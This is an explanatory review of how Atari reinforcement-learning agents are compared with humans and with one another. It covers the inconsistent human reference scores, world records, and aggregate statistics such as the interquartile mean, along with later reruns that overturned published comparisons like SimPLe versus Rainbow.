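To call an agent human-level, researchers have to choose a human to compare it with. Most Atari papers since 2015 use the scores of one games tester, or a later table that many researchers treat as the same thing. Researchers now use "human-level" for four different claims: that an agent beats this tester, beats typical players, beats the best players, or learns as fast as people do. Comparing an agent with the usual reference scores directly tests only the first claim.

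### One tester with two hours of practice

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with one professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The human score for each game was the tester's average score over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at normal speed with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

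The scores therefore describe someone who is good at games in general but new to each of these. This makes it fair both for Toromanoff and colleagues to call them a "beginner" baseline and for the DQN paper to stress that the tester was a professional. One person's scores don't show how much people vary, so they can't show how typical players would do. The tester was also weak at some games, losing to the computer by an average of 8.9 points in Tennis and 15.5 in Double Dunk, so an agent can beat those scores and still lose every match.

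Mnih and colleagues counted DQN as human-level on any game where its normalised score was above 75%, with 100% being the human tester's score. DQN passed that threshold on 29 of 49 games but beat the tester on only 23. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Nair and colleagues, reused the 75% threshold for Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once.

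### Two sets of human scores

Later papers did not always copy the same human scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints the DQN paper's scores and credits them to that paper. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Wang and colleagues, appeared two months later and lists human scores for 57 games. On the 49 games in both tables, the scores for random play are identical, but the human scores match on only 16. Wang and colleagues' human score is higher on 23 games and lower on ten.

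The table below normalises DQN's 2015 scores with each set.

| Game | Random play | Human, DQN paper | Human, later table | DQN | DQN, first human score | DQN, later human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 5,775 | 16,927 | 6,846 | 120% | 39% |
| Enduro | 0 | 310 | 861 | 302 | 97% | 35% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −38.7 | −0.8 | 94% | 172% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 6,952 | 2,311 | 13% | 30% |
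| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 401 | 1,327% | 1,387% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −8.3 | −1.6 | 149% | 143% |

In Beam Rider, DQN either beats the human or earns well under half the human's margin over random play, depending on which of two human scores is used. The 2013 DQN paper used a third human score, 7,456.

A longer time limit might explain why the later scores are higher in Beam Rider and Enduro, but not why the Ms. Pac-Man score fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues also list a human score of 15,375 in Ms. Pac-Man for games that begin partway through and count only the points scored from then on. A player should not score more than twice as much from a late start as from the beginning, so the two figures probably come from different sessions.

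Citations for the human scores are also unreliable. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute their human scores to the DQN paper, but their numbers match the later table and include seven games that the DQN paper did not test. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits its human scores for games with human starts to van Hasselt and colleagues, although Nair and colleagues had already published the same numbers.

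DQN's best-known result depends on these choices:

| Human scores | Threshold | Games on which DQN passes, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN paper | 75% | 29 |
| DQN paper | 100% | 23 |
| Later table | 75% | 26 |
| Human starts, Nair and colleagues | 75% | 19 |

The last row differs in how DQN was tested as well as in the human scores. Nair and colleagues started DQN from 100 positions in a professional's games and let it play until 30 minutes had passed, counting the time the human had taken to reach each position. DQN's median normalised score was 93.5% in the original test and 47.5% in this one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. The claim that DQN reached 75% on more than half the games holds with either set of standard human scores, but not when DQN starts from the professional's positions.

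### Why the same skill can score 25% or 1,383%

If the human did little better than random play, even a modest agent gets an enormous normalised score. With the later human scores, 400 points in Breakout and 2,000 in Ms. Pac-Man come to:

Breakout: (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 398.3 / 28.8 ≈ 1,383%

Ms. Pac-Man: (2,000 − 307.3) / (6,951.6 − 307.3) = 1,692.7 / 6,644.3 ≈ 25%

In Breakout, the tester missed the ball often enough to average about 30 points, whereas a program with fast, consistent reactions can keep it in play much longer. These percentages therefore don't show that the agent is 55 times better at the game. Using the DQN paper's human score lowers the Ms. Pac-Man result to 11%.

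The choice of human score table can decide whether an agent counts as superhuman. In a small extra experiment, Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN with ten copies playing in parallel, and it averaged 9,901 points in Ms. Pac-Man. Its human-normalized score is about 144% using the later human score and 62% using the original one.

The human tester's margin over random play is smallest in games where the tester struggled. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the later table gives −18.6 for random play and −16.4 for the human, a margin of 2.2 points. The DQN agent in that paper lost by an average of 6.6 points, but its human-normalized score was above 500%.

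The scale does not work for Video Pinball with human starts. The human scored 15,641 and random play scored 20,452, so the formula gives better agents lower percentages. Nair and colleagues left the game out of their main chart for this reason. Wang and colleagues' percentages for Video Pinball, like the mean gain reported for Pop-Art, fit the formula only if the random score is set to 0. For Video Pinball games played from the beginning, Wang and colleagues report 1,114% for DQN, but using the actual random score gives about 12,800%.

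### World records as the human reference

To compare agents with the best human players, Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video-game scores. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, while Rainbow's published median was about 200% and its mean about 800%. An agent can therefore double the tester's margin over random play and still be far below the best human play. If 100% is instead set at the world record, a score of 400 in Breakout is about 46%, and 2,000 in Ms. Pac-Man is about 0.6%.

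The mean exaggerates the gap. The Video Pinball record is 89,218,328 points, and the human reference is less than 2,000 points above random play, so the record gives a human-normalized score of about 4.6 million per cent. According to the paper's table, that one game accounts for about 85% of the mean, which would be roughly 15,000% without it. The median, which one extreme game hardly affects, still shows a large gap.

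*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) also argues that the usual criteria for superhuman performance underestimate how well people can play, and proposes a benchmark based on world records.

Records are also flawed references. Specialists set them after long practice, sometimes in sessions lasting many hours. A record is the best result from many attempts by many people, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues average an agent's score over 100 games, so an agent as good as the record holder would usually score less than 100% of the record.

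The records also vary in quality. Seven of them are either 999,999 or 1,000,000, which suggests that the score counter set the limit rather than the player's skill. The record for Star Gunner was only 77,400, and the dueling network that Wang and colleagues tested in 2015 had already scored 89,238. Toromanoff and colleagues found no record for Double Dunk, Elevator Action or Tennis. They had to estimate four others, partly because the website sometimes lists a time or distance instead of a score. Someone also has to verify that each record is genuine and that the player used the same version and difficulty setting as the agent.

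World records are suitable for testing a claim that an agent beats the best human players, but they are a poor test of whether it plays competently, because most people who know a game well would score only a tiny fraction of the record.

### Agent57 beats the reference on every game

By 2019 the best agents beat the usual human reference score on most games. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, beat it on 51 of 57 games. R2D2, which gives DQN a memory and many parallel copies of the game, beat it on 52. On the remaining games they often learned almost nothing. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the reference score on all 57.

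The games that earlier agents failed fell mainly into two groups. Some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, require long exploration before the first reward. Others, such as Skiing, reward or punish actions long after the player takes them. Agent57 handles both by learning 32 policies, each with its own discount factor γ and its own weight β on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

training reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

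At the start of each episode, a controller chooses one of the policies, usually one that has recently earned high game scores. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run, and the controller soon settled on policies with a high γ. The highest value available was 0.9999, which gives a horizon of about 11 minutes, compared with less than seven seconds for DQN. R2D2 also beat the human score in Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable on other games.

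Agent57 needed far more practice than the tester. It passed the human reference score on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about 2.6 years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

The human reference score in Skiing was also one of the hardest to beat. Random play scores −17,098, the human scored −4,337 and perfect play scores −3,272, so the human covered 92% of the distance from random to perfect play. In Breakout, the human covered about 3% of the distance from random play to the world record. Beating the reference on all 57 games therefore requires near-perfect play in some games and very little skill in others.

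Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged each game's results over six seeds and reported the highest average reached during training, which also helped their scores a little. They acknowledge that the human reference may underestimate how well people can play, and they treat it as a sign of reasonable performance. They also note that all algorithms at the time were still far from optimal on some games.

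In 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduced MEME, an agent that passed the same reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. The "200x" in the title is the ratio of these totals, each of which depends on the agent's slowest game. The average reduction per game was 63-fold. After 200 million frames, the usual training budget, MEME was above the reference on 54 games. Even so, 390 million frames is about 75 days of play, or 900 times as long as the tester's practice.

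### Where the best agents stand now

The two references can give opposite impressions of the same score. These examples use the later table of human scores and the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected:

| Agent | Game | Score | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network, 2015 | Star Gunner | 89,238 | 924% | 115% |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | Montezuma's Revenge | 1,731,645 | 36,430% | 142% |
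| MEME, 2022 | Berzerk | 45,730 | 1,819% | 4% |

In Berzerk, MEME's margin over random play was 18 times the human tester's but only about 4% of the record holder's. Go-Explore beat the record in Montezuma's Revenge, but it used hand-written information about the game and searched a deterministic version of it.

In 2023 Fan and colleagues reported that an agent trained for a billion frames had beaten 24 human world records. Its mean human-normalized score was above 10,000%, but it still fell short of the record on most of the 57 games.

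Recent results on the usual scale are very high. In 2025, Disco57, a learning rule from the same project as Disco103, averaged a normalised score of about 1,386% over the middle half of its results. That figure doesn't show how close Disco57 came to the records, because the gap between the tester's score and the record varies so much from game to game.

Some researchers now focus on agents that learn the hardest games with less computing power. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduced Wayfarer, which learns from one running copy of the game instead of many in parallel. It discovers reusable behaviours, such as crossing a room, and can choose one as a single long action. Wayfarer set a new state of the art for agents of this kind on ten difficult games and improved most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agent57 had already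 outscored the human tester on all ten in 2020, using many copies of each game.

### Do agents learn as fast as people?

Atari 100k allows about 1.9 hours of play per game, almost the same as the tester's practice time. EfficientZero passed 100% on the median game under this limit in 2021. The title of Schwarzer and colleagues' 2023 paper credits their agent, BBF, with "human-level efficiency." These agents came close to the tester's overall level after a similar amount of play, whereas Agent57 needed decades of play for Skiing.

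The comparison covers only 26 games, which Kaiser and colleagues chose because existing algorithms could already learn them. It therefore leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Skiing, where earlier agents needed the most data. The two-hour budget also excludes the runs that researchers used to design the agent and choose its settings before the final training run.

Many of these agents, like DreamerV3, also practise inside a learned model of the game, called a world model. Lu and colleagues tested how much four such models had learned about the games by freezing each one and training a new policy entirely inside it. For each model, the new policies scored lower than the original agents on at least 22 of the 26 games. For STORM, they scored lower on all 26, and the Pong score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible score.

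A strong score after two hours therefore doesn't mean the agent has learned a reliable model of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest the models may work mainly by producing variations on the agent's recent experience, although their follow-up tests only partly supported this. They trained each original agent with one seed, but the drop was consistent across most games.

The two-hour comparison does not account for what people know before they start playing. A new player already knows that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous, whereas most Atari agents start with random network weights. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of River Raid, where shooting a fuel tank earns points immediately but collecting it lets the player stay alive longer. A person can guess what fuel is for, while an agent has to discover it through play. An agent that matches the tester after two hours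 has therefore learned more in that time than the tester did.

However, the tester's average after two hours does not show how quickly the tester learned. In 2017, Tsividis and colleagues recorded people learning several Atari games and found that the players could do well within minutes. If the tester was close to the final score after ten minutes, an agent that needed the full two hours learned much more slowly. A proper comparison would measure a group of new players and the agent after the same amounts of practice, for example five minutes, 30 minutes and two hours.

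## How does the way scores are summarised decide which algorithm wins?

Even after human normalisation, each algorithm has up to 57 scores, one per game. Researchers usually reduce these to one number, and the method they use can change which algorithm ranks first. The ranking can also depend on how many times they train each algorithm, when in training they record the score, and which games they include.

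### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose two algorithms play eight games and get these human-normalised scores, where 1 is the human reference:

- A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 2 and 14
- B: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2

| Summary | Calculation | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all eight scores | 2.46 | 0.90 | A |
| Median | Average the fourth and fifth scores | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
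| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Drop the two lowest and two highest, then average the other four | 0.85 | 0.90 | B |

A wins on the mean because of one game. Without the score of 14, its mean would be 0.81. The median avoids this problem but uses only the two middle scores, so A's median would stay at 0.95 even if its three lowest scores fell to zero. That change would lower A's IQM from 0.85 to 0.78, because the IQM uses the middle half of the scores.

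Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the IQM for these reasons, and it has since become a standard measure. In their comparison on 55 Atari games, two agents had normalised scores above 50 in James Bond, so that game alone added at least 0.9 to each agent's mean.

Researchers calculate the interquartile mean (IQM) from the scores of individual training runs. Each run trains the algorithm from scratch on one game, with its own random seed. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the IQM is the average of the middle half of those scores. For the usual median, researchers first average the scores for each game and then take the median of the 26 averages.

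Pooling can hide occasional failures. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, describes a method that ranked second on IQM but fifth on the median because some of its runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes. The IQM excludes the lowest quarter of runs, which included these. On Atari, that quarter often includes runs on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, so an agent could make some progress on the hardest games without raising its IQM.

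Agarwal and colleagues suggest extra measures for this. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, usually 1, with scores above the target counting as no shortfall. The gap is 0.31 for A and 0.14 for B, so B does better. They also suggest averaging only the lowest quarter of scores, to measure progress on the hardest games.

### How far can a few runs mislead?

Training the same algorithm again with a different seed can give a very different score. Most papers on Atari 100k, the two-hour test on 26 games, used only three or five runs per game. More runs take a lot of computing, especially in the full-length test, where five runs on 50 or more games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

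To measure the effect of using so few runs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then imitated smaller studies by drawing a few of the 100 runs at random and calculating the median, and they repeated this 100,000 times.

The medians varied so much that some published values were far from the algorithm's average result. OTR had higher published scores than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. With five runs each, the plausible range for SPR's advantage over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so either algorithm could be better.

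Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliably comparing medians on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even two separate sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, SPR, could have medians that differed by 20%. Detecting the same improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean (IQM) than with the median.

A median from a few runs can also be too high or too low on average. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.4 on one game and 0.6 on another. On a third, it scores 0 in three-quarters of runs and 2 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. The true median of the three averages is 0.5. But with one run per game, the median is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.45. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of its average lead over a version of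 DrQ with standard settings.

The same team also re-examined results from the full 200-million-frame test. Researchers had considered C51 much better than DQN, but their plausible ranges overlapped substantially when DQN used a newer optimiser, Adam. The ranges for Munchausen-IQN and a simplified Rainbow also overlapped, although the paper introducing Munchausen-IQN had reported a higher median for it.

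Two algorithms whose ranges overlap may still differ in performance. SPR's advantage over DER, for example, was unclear with 5 to 15 runs but became clear with more. Calculating a range for the difference itself is better, as *ANO* (2026) does for the training algorithms ANO and PAPO. ANO had the highest IQM on Atari, but the range for its lead over PAPO was −0.10 to 0.11, so the result does not show which is better.

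### Confidence intervals and performance profiles

These plausible ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating them with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the runs a study already has:

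1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study had, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A check against 200 runs of DER showed that the intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for single games were much less reliable, and many were still too narrow with 30 runs.

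These intervals show how much the result might change with new runs on the same games, but not how much it might change with different games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider. The wider intervals are more relevant to claims about general competence.

A performance profile avoids reducing the results to one number. It is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. For algorithms A and B, with one run per game, three points on the curves are:

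| Threshold | A: share above it | B: share above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

B is more likely to reach half the human reference, while A is more likely to exceed the reference by a wide margin. If one algorithm's curve were at least as high as the other's everywhere, that algorithm would do at least as well on the mean, the IQM and the median of the pooled runs, but real curves often cross. In the 200-million-frame results, IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse at lower ones, so their order depends on how much weight the summary gives very high scores.

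### The best score or the last 100 games?

Scores can rise and fall during training, so researchers also have to choose when to measure them. For the 2015 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues tested the agent regularly during training and reported results for the best version. Many later papers did the same.

Machado and colleagues argue that reporting an agent's best score hides unstable learning. In Centipede, their Sarsa agent reached a high score early and then got much worse, while DQN had a lower best score but performed more steadily. They recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training games, ideally at several points in training. An agent that learns a good strategy and then loses it will score poorly on this measure.

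Reporting the best of several measurements also inflates the score. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 1,000 points, but each test has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 200. The best of ten tests will average about 1,300 points, and the best of 100 about 1,500. The inflation is greater for agents whose scores vary more, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare two algorithms. They can avoid it by saving the best version of the agent and testing it again on new episodes of the same game.

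The way scores were summarised affected published comparisons on Atari 100k. CURL's reported scores were the highest of ten tests during training. CURL had appeared to be better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL. Another algorithm, SUNRISE, was reported using the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER, using a dummy setting that changed nothing, and found that the selection explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

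Some researchers defend reporting the best of several runs because a user could train an agent many times and keep the best one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training N times and keeping the best is a different algorithm, and the best of N runs is only one result from it. Researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times to evaluate it properly.

Another option is to average the score over all of training, which rewards fast learning and can also change the ranking. On ten difficult games, Lintunen and Machado found that IQN and Rainbow swapped places when scored by this average instead of by the last tenth of training. In the ANO comparison, ANO had a clear lead of 0.072 over PAPO when averaged over the whole run. But an agent that learns early and then collapses can still have a high average.

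### Which games should count?

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, using five seeds per game and reporting the interquartile mean with 95% confidence intervals. Which algorithm ranked higher could depend on the subset. Researchers who test on different small sets of games can therefore reach different conclusions, even if they all use the recommended statistics.

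Small subsets of games are attractive because testing on the full set is expensive. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated that training Rainbow once on all 57 games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and costs between $10,670 and $35,759. They looked for the five games whose scores would best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57.

They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and put each normalised score, as a percentage, on a logarithmic scale:

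log score = log₁₀(1 + max(0, normalised score))

The Atari-5 paper used the logarithm of each score to keep games with enormous scores from dominating the calculation. For every possible set of five games, it fitted a formula that predicts the overall median from a weighted sum of the five log scores. It chose the set with the smallest errors on algorithms left out of the fitting.

| Games | Typical error in the predicted median |
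|---|---|
| Name This Game | 27.4% |
| Atari-5: Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix, Q\*bert | 10.4% |
| Atari-10: the Atari-5 games and five more | 7.2% |
| The seven games in the 2013 DQN paper | 38.9% |

Scores on the single game Name This Game predicted an algorithm's median score better than scores on the seven games in the first DQN paper did. One of those seven, Pong, is a poor predictor of overall performance because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score.

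Five games can predict the median well because many Atari games produce similar results. The most closely related pair was Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules. This overlap is also a weakness of the full set, because an average over all 57 games can count much the same skill more than once.

An error of 10% is still large enough to reverse close rankings. IQN's actual median was 237% and Rainbow's was 227%, but Atari-5 predicted 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow. When Aitchison and colleagues tested their method on a paper they had not used for fitting, it also reversed the order of C51 and IQN. Atari-5 predicts results on hard exploration games poorly, so the researchers recommend testing those games separately.

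The Atari-5 score comes from the fitted formula, so a plain average of the five games can't replace it. Double Dunk could dominate that average because its human reference score is so close to the score from random play.

### One number or 57?

Castro recommends paying less attention to aggregate scores and more to individual games. He argues that researchers should use the ALE to understand why algorithms behave as they do, and an aggregate can't show which games improved or what those games have in common. For example, an algorithm that helps only with exploration might have the same IQM as one that improves aiming.

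But results on individual games are hard to interpret with only a few runs. If researchers compared two equally good algorithms on 57 games and tested each difference at the usual 5% level, they would expect about three false positives, and could then invent an explanation for each. Pooling the games gives a more reliable estimate of overall performance. It also gives readers a summary, which helps because, as Machado and colleagues point out, they can't easily compare 60 learning curves.

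It is better to report both the interquartile mean (IQM) and the number of games on which an algorithm does better. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reported that its algorithm had a 31% higher IQM than Double DQN and did better on 47 of 57 games. If the two algorithms were equally good, the chance of a result at least that one-sided would be less than one in a million. The improvement was therefore widespread, which the IQM alone would not have shown.

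Counting wins can also show a weaker result. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that a new version of the Atari 100k agent BBF beat the original on 15 of 26 games. An agent only as good as the original would win at least 15 games about 28% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of improvement. But win counts ignore the size of each difference, and the new agent had the highest performance profile overall.

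*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) combines results without averaging scores. It ranks eight agents on each of 57 games, then finds the overall ranking that differs least from those 57 rankings. This stops an enormous score in one game from counting more than a narrow win, but it also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a major one.

### How much do individual runs vary?

Someone who plans to train an agent only once needs to know how badly a run might go. A confidence interval for the average score does not show this, because it narrows as researchers add runs, even though the runs vary as much as before.

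Tanaka and Mahmood (*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs on each task. They argue that the standard deviation can be misleading because scores often don't follow a normal distribution. In a simulated pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of runs with the algorithm PPO failed, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the main cluster of failures.

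They also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of the Atari-5 games. They rescaled the scores so that 0% was the minimum for each game and 100% the maximum, then averaged these figures over the five games:

| Score over all of training | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.1% | 48.8% |
| Median | 23.2% | 56.7% |
| 95th percentile | 28.4% | 63.2% |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile | 17.4 points | 14.3 points |

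On average, a poor Rainbow run scored well above a good DQN run, so luck is very unlikely to explain Rainbow's lead on these five games, though Rainbow's runs varied almost as much as DQN's. The percentile range is accurate only with many runs, because with five runs it depends almost entirely on the best and worst.

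## Which published comparisons changed when the settings changed?

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde retrained Rainbow in 2019 under the rules Machado and colleagues recommend. They turned on sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, stopped telling the agent when it lost a life, and gave it all 18 joystick actions in every game. They compared its scores after 200 million frames, with a 30-minute limit, to human world records.

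| | Published Rainbow | Retrained Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.20% | 2.61% |
| Mean | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Games above the record | 2 | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points. Toromanoff and colleagues compare this drop with the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under similar rules, and conclude that the training procedure matters about as much as several years of improvements in algorithms.

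Comparing the 1.59-point gap between Rainbow's published and retrained medians with the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN overstates the effect of the rules. The first gap comes from 30-minute games, while the second comes from five-minute games and uses DQN scores from Machado and colleagues' earlier runs. The ratios also differ more than the point gaps do. Rainbow's five-minute median was 2.35%, which puts DQN's at about 0.55%, so Rainbow's was more than four times DQN's. Rainbow's published median was only 1.6 times its retrained one.

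The three rules may not account for the whole drop. The original Rainbow paper reported the best version of each agent, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training games, which would lower the score even if nothing else changed. They also used their own code, which sets the priority of new experiences differently, although they had checked the program it was based on against the original results for some games. Because they changed all three rules together, their experiment can't show which one lowered the score most.

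Chance is a less likely explanation. Most games had one seed, but Toromanoff and colleagues ran five seeds on 14 games, and the median over those games had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If both Rainbow medians vary that much, the 1.59-point gap between them is more than five times the standard deviation of the difference. This is only a rough check because the 14 games were not a random sample.

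The rerun matters most to anyone comparing a new agent with an old published score. Rainbow-IQN had a median of 2.81% under the new rules, which is much lower than Rainbow's published 4.20% but slightly higher than the 2.61% Rainbow scored when retrained.

### SimPLe and the undertrained baseline

A second dispute concerned learning from little data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) presented SimPLe, which trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, then lets an agent practise inside that simulated game. After 100,000 steps of real play, SimPLe beat Rainbow on 20 of 26 games.

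Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for the comparison, but not for a budget of 100,000 steps. They tried 12 combinations of three settings on Pong, training five agents with each for up to a million steps. With the best combination, the agent waited 20,000 steps before learning and then updated its network once every four steps. That schedule allows only 80,000 / 4 = 20,000 updates in the 100,000-step test.

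SimPLe's agent practised far more between real steps than Rainbow did. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue that Rainbow can do the same by replaying stored experiences more often. A perfect model that starts only from situations the agent has already seen would generate the same experiences the agent has stored, so an imperfect model used this way should not teach it more. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect a learned model to help in other ways, for example by letting the agent look ahead from a situation it has never met.

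A retuned Rainbow reportedly outscored SimPLe with less experience and less computing. It learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021). Rainbow's 3.2 million samples equal one batch of 32 for each of 100,000 steps, which is four times the usual rate of updates.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, made a similar argument and published the settings and scores for another retuned Rainbow. The "usual" values below are converted from frames to agent steps and come from the documentation of Dopamine, the software library that Kielak modified.

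| Setting | Usual Rainbow | Kielak's Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Network updates per step | 1/4 | 8 |
| Steps over which random actions become rare | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Steps between refreshes of the second network | 8,000 | 500 |

As the second row shows, the usual settings suit a short test poorly. An agent following the usual exploration schedule would still choose about 60% of its actions at random at the end of its 100,000 steps.

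The next table gives Kielak's scores for four games. The first two rows apply the usual human-normalised formula to all 26.

| | SimPLe | Rainbow, tuned by Kaiser and colleagues | Rainbow, tuned by Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 26 games | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Mean, 26 games | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Freeway | 16.7 | 0.1 | 25.0 |
| Hero | 2,657 | 2,676 | 6,459 |
| Pong | 12.8 | −19.5 | 1.3 |
| Crazy Climber | 62,584 | 12,558 | 21,328 |

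Kielak's Rainbow beat the earlier Rainbow on every game and SimPLe on 13 of 26. SimPLe has the higher mean and Kielak's Rainbow the higher median, so which of them did better overall depends on which average is used. SimPLe's most impressive result had been on Freeway, where it was more than ten times as data-efficient as the earlier Rainbow. Kielak's Rainbow outscored SimPLe there without learning a model.

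Kielak concludes that SimPLe's improvement came from extra updates and not from its model. The scores support this for Freeway but are less clear for Pong and Crazy Climber, where SimPLe stayed far ahead. SimPLe still had almost four times as many updates per real step as Kielak's Rainbow, which might explain those results too, but the experiment can't show whether it does. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train on one game, while Kielak's Rainbow took less than a day on eight processor cores.

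The two retuned versions of Rainbow later became standard baselines, known as DER and OTR. Both were among the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 times.

Kielak found the same problem in a comparison that involved no learned model. Episodic Backward Update (EBU) modifies DQN to replay whole episodes from end to start. In the original published results, EBU beat DQN on 20 of the 25 games that Kielak examined. When DQN updated its network at every step instead of every fourth, EBU won on only 14. An algorithm no better than DQN would win at least 14 of 25 games about a third of the time.

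### Optimisers, exploration and training length

The optimiser is the rule that turns each error into changes to the network's weights. DQN originally used RMSProp. Castro recounts that in 2021 he and Obando-Ceron improved DQN significantly just by replacing RMSProp with Adam. This helps explain why C51's lead over DQN became uncertain when Agarwal and colleagues compared C51 with a DQN that used Adam.

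Exploration settings also differed between published agents. During training, DQN kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, while the published settings for C51, Rainbow and IQN reduced this to 1%. Dopamine's developers found that DQN also does much better at 1%, so they gave all four agents the same exploration and update schedules, but kept each agent's published optimiser and learning rate. Their comparison is fairer than one between the original papers, but it still mixes the effect of each algorithm with that of its optimiser.

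Obando-Ceron, Castro and two colleagues tested hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a learning algorithm, much more widely in 2024. Castro reports that the choice of settings changed both the scores and the ranking of the algorithms, and that the effects varied widely between games. An algorithm that wins at the settings its designers chose can therefore lose at equally reasonable ones.

Training length changed the rankings too. Since 2020 researchers have trained agents for 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million or 200 million frames, often because of the computing available to them. An agent that learns quickly can lead in a short test but be overtaken in a longer one by an agent that keeps improving. Length also affects which settings are best. Kaiser and colleagues found that one update every four steps worked best over a million steps of Pong, while Kielak found that eight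 updates per step worked best in a shorter test. To guard against this problem, Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF beyond its 100,000-step budget to check that it kept improving.

### All 18 actions or the minimal set

Castro also trained DQN with the full and minimal action sets, using five seeds for each, and found that the choice can greatly affect scores. He points out that the minimal set can make games easier or harder than their designers intended.

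Toromanoff and colleagues report that the minimal action set for some games has changed between versions of the ALE, and that one such change caused a failed attempt to reproduce DQN's score on Breakout.

They also suspect that the full set makes it harder to learn to press fire after losing a life, because the agent has more actions to try. In Breakout, however, an agent that chooses actions at random is more likely to serve the ball with the full set. Any action that includes fire serves the ball, according to the Farama Foundation. Nine of the 18 actions in the full set include fire, compared with one of the four in the minimal set, so a random choice serves the ball half the time with the full set and a quarter of the time with the minimal one. The full set may still slow learning during the rest of the game, when the agent has to estimate values for many actions that do the same thing.

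### Which gains survived?

| Published result | What changed in the later comparison | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow beats DQN | Sticky actions and no life signal for both | Rainbow's median is about four times DQN's |
| SimPLe beats Rainbow on 20 of 26 games | 32 times as many updates for Rainbow, with faster schedules | SimPLe wins 13 of 26 |
| EBU beats DQN on 20 of 25 games | Four times as many updates for DQN, with faster schedules | EBU wins 14 of 25 |
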